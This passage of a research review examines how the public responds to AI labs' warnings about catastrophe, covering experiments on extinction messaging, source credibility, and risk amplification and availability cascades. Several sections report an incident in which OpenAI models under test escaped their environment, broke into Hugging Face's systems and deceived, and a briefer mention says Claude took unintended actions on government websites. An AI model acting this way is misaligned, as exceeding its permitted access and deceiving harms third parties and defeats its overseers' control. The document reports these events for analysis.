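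The findings apply less well to warnings about catastrophe. A lab can measure a current error rate more precisely by running more tests, but the chance that AI will cause human extinction is a guess about the future that more sampling can't make precise. The experiments also used official statisticians, whom the BBC's readers already trusted, and people may be less forgiving of a company describing its own product.

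### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics of the labs share Sarah Shoker's worry that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second study.

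One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Everyone then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

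The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average rating compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

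Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, enough that some differences will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only three of the changes in the table remained statistically significant: the two increases in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm, and the increase of 0.18 for immediate harm in Study 1. The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

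The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only sign of distraction in the table. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not recur in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants. In Study 3, people in every group, including those who had just read five headlines about the end of humanity, thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence that a brief reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss present harms. They are weaker evidence about what people do with limited time and attention, because someone who gives both kinds of risk a high rating may join only one campaign. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments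 also don't show whether warnings about extinction divert journalists and governments from present harms when they choose what to cover and regulate.

### Longer warnings

Longer texts seem to have larger effects than five headlines. In a survey experiment from May 2024, 877 Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on the dangers of AI, and 829 read one of similar length on its benefits. Both articles covered subjects such as health care, public safety and education. A control group of 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

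The article on dangers lowered people's expectations of how AI would affect jobs, health care and other parts of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the article on benefits raised them by 0.40. Support for developing AI fell by 0.67 points after the article on dangers and rose by 0.24 after the article on benefits. The article on dangers also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the article on benefits did not reduce it. Opinions moved much less in an earlier experiment with one-sentence messages, where support for developing AI was 55% among people who read a negative sentence and 58% among those who read neither a positive nor a negative one.

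Bad news about AI thus changed opinion two to three times as much as good news. A preregistered experiment with 2,000 American and British managers found a similar imbalance. A video about AI displacing workers made them less willing to adopt AI, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, while a video about productivity had no significant effect on average. Executives often describe AI as both a great benefit and a great danger in the same speech. If the imbalance holds within a single message, the danger will influence listeners more than the benefit.

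The article experiment has two weaknesses as a guide to labs' warnings. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so it probably kept more inattentive people than the other two groups. The negative article also combined several dangers, including errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write, so the experiment cannot show which of them changed people's minds.

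*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment, which mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were a person affects how people see it. For 718 participants, it made little difference whether a text described how models "think" or referred to the mechanisms behind them. Another 97 people read the researchers' "Doomsday packet" of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms.

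The Doomsday readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit a real change in views than no change. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and about 37 for testing. Readers' views on whether AI would replace human workers stayed about the same. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views changed about humans losing control of AI, a central theme of catastrophic warnings.

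The loss of confidence in testing could be a problem for labs, which tend to present tests as the answer to the dangers they describe. Readers may accept that the dangers are real and still doubt that tests can address them. However, the evidence comes from a small group, and Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers before and after reading, without a comparison group that read something neutral. The questions about testing and loss of control also changed between the two surveys, which could explain some of the shift.

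Hearing the case in person may change minds even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard University event that included a talk and a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the probability that advanced AI, developed unimpeded, would cause an existential catastrophe rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. People who knew less about the subject tended to change their estimates more. However, the audience had chosen to attend, and their estimates were already high. There was no control group, and some attendees may have wanted to please the speakers.

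### Which risks make people want to act

Campaigners have asked which warnings make people want to act, because concern alone doesn't put pressure on governments. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Over two days in October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

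Of the six themes, jobs scored highest overall, children second and existential risk lowest. It ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

This conclusion is stronger than the method allows. When people must choose between messages, some theme has to finish last, even if all six are persuasive. The survey had no control group, so it cannot show whether the messages on existential risk made people more willing to act than no message at all. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can drag down the average. Without a message about an AI therapist who made the user doubt reality, the mental health theme would have averaged zero instead of clearly negative. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations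 that want to mobilise the public on AI, measured which messages people preferred, but not whether anyone signed a petition.

They offer three explanations for the weakness of extinction messages: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. The survey tested none of these, and other evidence is mixed. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign that frightening messages generally backfire. *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022), a 21-laboratory project, failed to reproduce a well-known experiment on how people defend themselves against reminders of death. The third explanation also fits poorly with Travis M.'s survey in *What's scaring people about AI?*, where only 2.4% of participants worried more about AI's effects on themselves than on society.

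Extinction also came last in a randomised trial in Britain, but the other themes ranked differently. Social Change Lab, a research organisation, planned to test how different AI harms affect people's intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition, according to *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund. It ran a trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores rank the harms against one another and are not percentages of people willing to act.

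Messages about jobs did best in the American survey but only moderately well in the British trial. The two studies differed in country, method and list of harms, and the American survey had no environmental theme. Messages about extinction came last in both despite these differences, which makes their weakness more credible. More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but this figure covers the whole sample, so it doesn't show the effect of any one message. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but the researchers did not assign people to be angry, so the angry participants may already have been more willing to act.

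Warnings about extinction might be more convincing if people could connect the risk to something that has already happened. Engagious held focus groups of American conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026 and recorded their reactions to a script as they listened. In the July script, Engagious used warnings from Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk to argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced them with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and a future catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

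If this result holds up, a candid incident report could do more to make catastrophic risk believable than an essay by a chief executive. However, Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and the scripts differed in other ways. For example, only one included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The messenger may also matter. Boston College's *Mobilizing action* (2026) describes four studies with roughly 55,000 people in which scientists and public consensus persuaded Americans more than leaders in government and industry did.

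### Beyond a single reading

The public has heard the same labs issue warnings for years, but participants in these three experiments saw the material and answered questions in a single session. Hoes and Gilardi used rewritten headlines, the May 2024 experiment used invented articles, and Trippenbach and colleagues used short campaign messages. Repetition might slowly increase the effect of a warning, or people might stop listening, especially if the predicted disaster doesn't arrive. Hou and colleagues similarly acknowledge that in their work on wording, an effect too small to detect after one reading could build up over time.

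Research on other political subjects suggests that the effect of a single warning fades quickly. In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) found that when people received competing messages days or weeks apart, most gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had decayed. A lab's warning in September may therefore have little effect on public opinion by November if a politician has since dismissed it. Both labs and the opponents who answer them gain an advantage by repeating their messages.

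Information can change people's opinions about AI even when personal experience does not. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to take tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm, and surveyed them weeks later about the use of AI in public policy. Working for an algorithm had little effect on their views, but factual information about the technology could shift them significantly, according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). Efforts to inform the public may therefore be useful, since people apparently don't learn all they need to know about AI by using it.

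Few of the AI experiments tested whether warnings improve understanding. Hou and colleagues gave a comprehension test, but used it to exclude people who scored below seven out of nine, which reduced their sample from 900 to 815. The remaining participants were paid and had read the texts carefully. Many users who see a notice beneath a chat window will only glance at it, and a study that excludes inattentive readers cannot show how the notice affects them.

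*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) comes closer to testing a warning in use. The researchers asked people for their view on a topic, then showed a random subset a general warning before everyone talked with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. After at least three exchanges, they all gave their view again. The warning helped people resist persuasion. In one of the studies, a third group also learned the particular chatbot's motives.

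Labs could run similar experiments on the notices in their own products. For example, OpenAI could show a random group of ChatGPT users a warning about invented citations and measure whether they open the cited sources more often than users who see no warning. It could repeat the measurement after a month to see whether people had stopped noticing the warning.

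## Are companies believed when they warn about their own products?

Source credibility is how expert and honest an audience thinks a speaker is. AI labs know more about their own models than almost anyone else, so whether people believe their warnings depends mainly on how honest the labs seem. Research on persuasion supports two opposite predictions. A company that warns about its own product may be unusually convincing because it seems to be speaking against its interests. Or people may distrust the company and discount the warning as they would anything else it said.

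### Speaking against one's own interest

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read what looked like a newspaper interview about the courts, with either a habitual criminal or a respected public official. When the criminal argued for more lenient courts, which would have helped him, he persuaded nobody, and opinions moved slightly the other way. When he argued for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as the official.

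Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken offered an explanation in 1978. Listeners consider why a speaker is taking a position, and may suspect that the speaker's background has produced a one-sided view of the facts or that the speaker is telling an audience what it wants to hear. In their experiment, participants read a speech that put the environment ahead of a company's interests. The speech was more persuasive when the speaker had ties to business, or was addressing business supporters, than when participants could have predicted the speaker's position. Participants also thought speakers who took an unexpected position were less biased.

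According to a Macmillan social psychology textbook, people can gain trust and influence by arguing against their apparent self-interest, and credibility is a handy shortcut for people who are not thinking hard about a message. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested a similar idea using likability instead of credibility. Students read either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable communicator. The number of arguments influenced students who expected to discuss the topic later, but the communicator's likability did not. For students who expected to discuss something else, likability mattered more.

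Most voters rank AI well below other issues, so they probably resemble the less involved students, and who gives a warning may matter a lot to them. It may matter less to a legislator's aide who has to draft a bill. However, likability is different from honesty, so an involved reader could still care whether a speaker is lying.

### Revealing bad news first

"Stealing thunder" means revealing bad news about yourself before somebody else does. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested it in 1993 with 257 college students, who acted as jurors in a simulated criminal trial. The prosecution revealed damaging evidence about the defendant in one version, while in another the defence lawyer brought it up first and the prosecution then repeated it. The evidence did the defendant less harm when the defence raised it first, apparently because this made the defence more credible. A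 second experiment, with a civil trial, had a similar result.

In a 2005 study by Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, people who read that a company had disclosed its own crisis found the company more credible than did people who read that someone else had disclosed the crisis first. The first group also considered the crisis less severe.

The second finding suggests a drawback to candour. When Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on government websites, it may have gained credibility by speaking first, but readers may also have taken the incidents less seriously than if a journalist had exposed them. Nobody seems to have tested this with a real AI incident.

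### Discounting a distrusted speaker

The opposite prediction, that people are less persuaded by sources they distrust, is older. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students identical articles with different attributions. An article about atomic submarines, for example, was attributed either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately afterwards, a net 23% of opinions had shifted towards the article's position when the source was trustworthy, compared with 7% when it was not.

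Four weeks later the two groups had shifted about equally, because people no longer connected what they had read with its source. A warning from a distrusted executive could therefore, in principle, become more persuasive as people forget who gave it. But in 1988 Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues found that this delayed effect was reliable only when people learned the source after reading the message. News stories about AI warnings usually name the executive at the start, so labs cannot count on this effect.

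In 2000 Michael Siegrist, a Swiss researcher on risk perception, and George Cvetkovich asked people about 25 hazards. When participants knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities in charge saw less risk and more benefit. When they knew a hazard well, trust made no significant difference, presumably because they could judge for themselves.

Chatbot users can judge some warnings for themselves. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of warnings about chatbots' health information, some participants compared the warnings with their own experience. One objected that a chatbot "will tell me the source sometimes", while another thought the warning's explanation accounted for many of the results they had seen. People can't check warnings about human extinction against their own experience, so they have to rely much more on whether they trust the speaker.

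Siegrist and Cvetkovich's finding also shows that people discount warnings and reassurances differently. People who distrust a company tend to think its technology is riskier, so they have a reason to reject its claim that the technology is safe, but they may agree with a warning that it is dangerous even though they distrust the speaker. In another study, from 2001, Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that people had more confidence in research that indicated a health danger than in research that found none. Distrust should therefore hurt a lab more when it describes its safeguards than when it describes the danger.

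### Admitting a conflict of interest

A lab could try to deal with distrust by admitting that it profits from AI. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in 2005 how such an admission can backfire. They asked students to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who had examined the jar closely, advised them. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high.

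| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about $16 | about $14 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High estimate, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosing advisers' conflicts of interest made their advice worse. The advisers exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt that the estimators had fair warning, or because they expected the advice to be discounted. The estimators did discount it, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were less accurate than those of people who didn't know about the conflict.

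The estimators knew that their advisers wanted them to guess high, but someone who hears a warning from an AI lab may not know in which direction to correct it. The lab could be exaggerating the danger to make its models seem powerful, or playing it down to keep customers and avoid lawsuits. If the lab discloses that it has a commercial interest in AI, listeners have a reason to be careful, but they still can't tell from the disclosure whether the real risk is higher or lower than the lab says.

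### Costly warnings and advertisements

Both predictions can be right, depending on how much listeners think a warning hurts the company. Napolitano was convincing because stricter courts would plainly have been bad for him. Readers might have reacted very differently if he had stood to gain from fear of crime, for example by selling burglar alarms.

A warning becomes less informative as it becomes more profitable for companies with safe products, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose a listener thinks a product is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that 60% of companies with dangerous products warn about them. If warnings drive customers away, few companies with safe products will issue one, say 10%. A warning should then raise the listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. If warnings instead attract investors,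 so that 50% of companies with safe products also issue them, the same warning should raise the estimate only to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%.

Lawyers "steal thunder" when they reveal evidence that hurts their own side before the opposing lawyer can. In 2003 Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams repeated a courtroom experiment on this practice, but in one version the opposing lawyer told the jurors that the other side had revealed the evidence first as a tactic. The benefit of revealing it first then largely disappeared. Critics who dismiss AI companies' warnings as marketing are similarly telling the public that the disclosure is a tactic.

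Warnings about extinction are especially open to this criticism because they also imply that the product is extraordinarily powerful. An error rate for questions about drug doses would be harder to use as an advertisement. If people trust a warning more when it could hurt the company, labs should be most credible when they disclose deployment risks, which they have the most legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet about. Actions should also be more convincing than essays. A pause in training, such as the one Anthropic announced in 2026, can delay a product, and a company that only wanted to advertise would have easier ways to do it.

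However, listeners have to notice that the warning conflicts with the speaker's self-interest. Someone who sees a ten-second clip of Dario Amodei may not know whether a proposed safety law would do more harm to Anthropic or to its smaller competitors. In the criminal's case, the interview itself made the conflict obvious.

### How much people trust AI companies

Surveys consistently find that Americans have little trust in AI companies. In the largest recent one, commissioned by the AI lab Anthropic (2026) for its Anthropic Public Record series, YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. State and local government scored 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%.

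Three other surveys covered related questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (Washington AI Network, 2026) reports a Morning Consult poll. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers businesses of all kinds.

| Survey | What people were asked about | Companies | Comparison |
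|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust to make decisions about AI | 15% trust AI companies | 43% trust independent experts |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 59% have little or none | 67% have little or none in the government to regulate AI |
| Washington AI Network | Trust to make decisions about AI | 13% trust AI chief executives "a lot", 34% "not at all" | 54% trust independent scientists "a lot" or "some" |
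| Gallup | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% trust them "a lot" or "some" | 31% a year earlier |

The gap between trust in chief executives and trust in scientists in the Morning Consult poll is smaller than it looks, because the 13% for executives counts only people who trust them "a lot", while the 54% for scientists also includes people who trust them "some". The Washington AI Network presented the results at a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and that sponsorship gives the network no obvious reason to understate trust in AI companies.

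None of these questions measures whether people believe companies' warnings. Believing a company's warnings is different from trusting it to make decisions, and the two can conflict. Someone who believes Amodei's warnings about catastrophe has a good reason not to let Anthropic decide how to develop AI. The 15% figure is therefore compatible with most Americans believing the warnings or with most dismissing them.

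Anthropic's publication of the figure illustrates how hard it is to tell a statement that hurts a company from one that helps it. Reporting that the public trusts AI companies least is embarrassing for an AI company. But on the same page, Anthropic promotes its proposal for mandatory independent testing, and low trust in companies strengthens the case for it.

The trends don't suggest that years of warnings have won companies much trust. In Pew's surveys, the share with little or no confidence in companies was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, though it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Gallup found that trust fell between 2025 and 2026 from 41% to 35% among Republicans and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30, but its question included every business that uses AI and its comparison covers only one year. Too much else happened in those years for these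 figures to show the effect of the warnings, and trust might have fallen further if the companies had said nothing.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of a national survey, conducted in February to March and June to July 2026, but neither included a question about trust in AI companies. The closest question was whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share who thought so went from 65% to 68%, a change within the margin of error. People might give that answer because they believe the companies' warnings or because they don't trust the companies to regulate themselves.

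### Who people believe about AI

Surveys by the public relations firm Edelman come closer to measuring whom people believe. One found that people trusted "someone like me" about twice as much as a chief executive or government leader to tell the truth about AI, according to Fortune (2025). An earlier one, covered by Fortune (2024), asked whom people trusted to inform them about innovations in general. Scientists and peers both scored 74%. Chief executives scored 51%, slightly ahead of the journalists (47%) and government leaders (45%) who might contradict them. Both questions cover promotional claims as well as warnings, and people may believe an executive who describes a danger more readily than one who promises a cure for cancer.

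The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey that asked 2,000 Americans whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. University researchers ranked first. One in five respondents trusted nobody, rising to 30% among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact. Some of the most worried people may therefore be the hardest for anyone to reach.

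The survey also included a quiz on what AI can already do. The 15% with the lowest scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as researchers at universities and nonprofits. This result fits Siegrist and Cvetkovich's finding that people rely on trust when they lack knowledge. It also means labs have relatively high credibility among the people least able to check their claims.

Frequent AI users are another receptive audience. In the Morning Consult poll, 34% of respondents trusted their member of Congress's judgement on regulating AI more than an AI chief executive's, 26% trusted the executive's more, and 40% were unsure. Among daily AI users, 44% trusted the executive's more and 34% their member of Congress's. This doesn't show that using a chatbot increases trust in its maker, because people who like AI may both use it more and think better of the people who make it. But a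 lab that warned its customers directly would reach people more inclined than most to trust it.

### Executives' warnings and a real incident

Engagious's focus groups are the most direct evidence on how Americans react to executives' warnings about AI. Engagious found that these warnings persuaded liberals but not conservatives in the July round. The August script described a real incident in which an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and this example persuaded both groups.

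The political difference is surprising because Pew found that Republicans have more confidence than Democrats in AI companies, and so might be expected to find the executives more convincing. Perhaps people who trust companies to develop AI responsibly also assume that the companies have the danger under control. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a 2023 survey, in which Americans who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing or banning AI development. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the people who trust a lab most may be among the least receptive to its calls for regulation.

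Engagious found that conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific rules to "more regulation", so they may also have disliked what the argument was leading to. If so, a different messenger might not help much. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025 found that AI itself was not a polarised issue, but that the parties differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

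The account of the incident may have worked better because listeners didn't have to decide whether Altman was sincere. The incident had happened to another company, which could confirm it. But the two scripts differed in other ways, and the full extent of the incident became public only between the two rounds. The groups were small, and Engagious published neither the number of participants nor their dial scores. The tests raise the possibility that accounts of incidents work better than executives' warnings, but they can't confirm it.

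Executives' credibility may also matter less for policy than the labs and their critics assume. In the first round, participants supported all six of the policies Engagious described, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. They were sceptical of optimism too, rejecting many of the claims about AI's benefits for health, food production and the economy when Engagious tested a script arguing against regulation.

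### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to receive the same AI warning from an executive, a departing employee or an independent scientist. Research on AI messages, such as the experiments Social Change Lab proposed on Manifund, has concentrated on which harm to describe rather than who describes it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that there is little strong evidence that warnings by authority figures have increased public interest in regulating AI. This is partly because so few researchers have run a suitable experiment.

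The nearest test is in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), which randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive or negative text about AI's environmental impact, from either a scientist or a journalist, or to read nothing. Participants then rated that impact from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered ratings by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a journalist. The positive text raised them by about 20 points in both cases.

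The messenger significantly affected only one of many outcomes, how much people wanted a fridge with AI. With so many comparisons, that result could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on home heating, in which four types of messenger had similar effects but the content of the message mattered a great deal.

These results should not reassure the labs much. The journalist in Brodeur's experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on science, and neither messenger had anything to sell. In the Boston College studies, by contrast, scientists persuaded Americans more than industry leaders did. The speaker's identity may make little difference when both speakers seem disinterested, but much more when one of them owns the product.

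An engineer who resigns in protest, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, gives up a salary to deliver a warning, and listeners can easily understand that cost. By the logic of the Napolitano experiment, the engineer should be more convincing than a chief executive who keeps the job. But listeners might suspect a grudge, or assume that a former employee knows less than the person in charge.

Researchers could test this fairly simply by writing one warning and randomly attributing it to a chief executive, a former employee or a university scientist. Half of each group could also read that the speaker had lost something by giving the warning, and the other half that the speaker stood to gain from it. If about half of participants believed the warning, the test would need about 1,600 people per speaker to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of five percentage points between two speakers.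 The total of 4,800 is as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third study. Researchers could repeat the test with a deployment risk, such as wrong advice about drug doses, to see whether labs are more credible when a disclosure is harder to mistake for advertising.

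## Why do some warnings spread while others vanish?

Outside an experiment, a warning reaches most people only if journalists, campaigners, colleagues or friends pass it on, and they pass on very little of what they see. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning in a public post that "the world is in peril". The post drew roughly a million views in two days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jacob Coxon posted a similar warning when he left the same company in September, and his post had more than 100 million views within days. Two theories about how alarm spreads, both developed from nuclear and environmental scares, help explain how such a gap can arise.

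### The social amplification of risk

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public alarm. A main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner, brought stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power. But in the 1980s the public took fairly little interest in radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, even though all three are serious, well-documented hazards. Kasperson and colleagues call this attenuation.

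The idea of amplification comes from communications theory, in which a signal travels from a source through transmitters to a receiver. Each transmitter strengthens some parts of the message and weakens others before passing it on. For risks, the transmitters are called "amplification stations" and include the scientists who assess a hazard, the institution that manages it, the news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders, public agencies, and people's friends and co-workers.

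Kasperson and colleagues propose seven steps by which stations change a signal:

1. Filtering. People take in only a fraction of the available information. A reporter may read the summary of a system card and skip the other 200 pages.
2. Decoding. They work out what the message means, including what its source implies about it.
3. Drawing inferences. They use mental shortcuts, such as comparing the hazard to an accident they remember.
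4. Attaching values. They might decide, for example, that a private company has no right to take such a risk on everyone's behalf.
5. Checking with others. They compare their interpretation with those of friends and colleagues.
6. Forming an intention. They decide to tolerate the risk or to oppose it.
7. Acting. They share the message, join a protest, or do nothing.

How far information spreads also depends on how much of it there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what images it calls up. Heavy coverage can increase alarm even when it is balanced, because reassurance rarely cancels out a frightening claim.

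News of an event also spreads further if people take the event as a sign of worse to come, a quality that Kasperson and colleagues call signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because everyone understands trains, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause a great deal because it suggests that nobody fully understands or controls the technology. Their list of events with high signal value includes officials who resign "in conscience", which the public takes as a sign that managers are concealing risks and cannot be trusted. That 1988 description fits both Coxon's resignation and Sharma's, so signal value alone cannot explain why one post travelled so much further than the other.

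Alarm can harm organisations that had nothing to do with the event that caused it. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of who had made it. Rival French producers had at first expected to benefit. An accident at one AI lab could similarly damage its competitors.

Evidence for the theory is suggestive. An early test, *Social amplification of risk*, examined 128 hazard events and concluded that media coverage and public perceptions substantially shaped their social and economic impacts. Amplification was also systematically related to the characteristics of the risks. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a 2015 experiment in which a message about a controversial topic amplified the risk as people passed it along a chain.

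The theory is better at describing a scare afterwards than at predicting one. It has so many stations and steps that an analyst can use it to explain almost any outcome. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever forecast public reactions.

### Availability cascades

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein argue that this habit can turn a few people's alarm into a self-reinforcing public belief. The more people express a fear, the more easily others can call it to mind, and the more plausible it seems.

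People join such a cascade because they want to learn from others or because they want approval. Someone who knows little about a chemical spill may reasonably conclude that it is dangerous because the neighbours think so, and this agreement then helps persuade the next neighbour. People who privately doubt the danger may keep quiet or pretend to agree to win approval, especially if critics have been called heartless. As some doubters fall silent, the remaining doubters hear fewer people who share their view.

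Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old canal where a company had buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. Newspaper stories alarmed residents in 1978. One of them, Lois Gibbs, organised petitions, went door to door, and helped keep the story in the news by taking coffins to the state capitol. Kuran and Sunstein call people like Gibbs "availability entrepreneurs". In 1980 someone leaked a study that reported chromosomal abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not yet reviewed it, but the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Congress passed a $1.6 billion clean-up law that year. Researchers later discredited the study, and in 1982 the EPA reported that 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater showed no evidence of contamination.

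A cascade can form around a true claim. Kuran and Sunstein write that campaigns of this kind often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, but that the same social process can keep a serious danger hidden. For example, if global warming is a grave problem but people who talk about it get a reputation as fanatics, those who agree may hide their opinion, which delays action until somebody speaks up. Lichtenberg concludes that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so Coxon's enormous audience doesn't make his claim any more credible than Sharma's.

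Scientists could check the fears about Love Canal by testing the soil, but they have no similar test for warnings about human extinction. That makes it much harder to say whether the public is overreacting or underreacting to those warnings.

Small differences can decide whether a cascade starts. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model that Kuran and Sunstein build on. A lab might have 100 worried employees, of whom the first will speak out alone, the second once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, until all 100 have spoken out. But if the second employee needs two colleagues to go first instead of one, nobody follows the first, and the staff look content although they are almost exactly as worried as in the first case.

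### How the Hugging Face incident became public

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The public learned about the incident in instalments over six weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face reports an intrusion by an autonomous AI system of unknown origin |
| July 21 | OpenAI says that its own models were responsible |
| July 28–29 | OpenAI adds further details, and Hugging Face publishes a technical account |
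| August 5 | OpenAI staff present more findings at the Black Hat security conference |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and two outside research groups publish a 91-page analysis |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know which model had powered the attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack as one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent. At that point, readers could assume that criminals or a foreign government had sent the agent.

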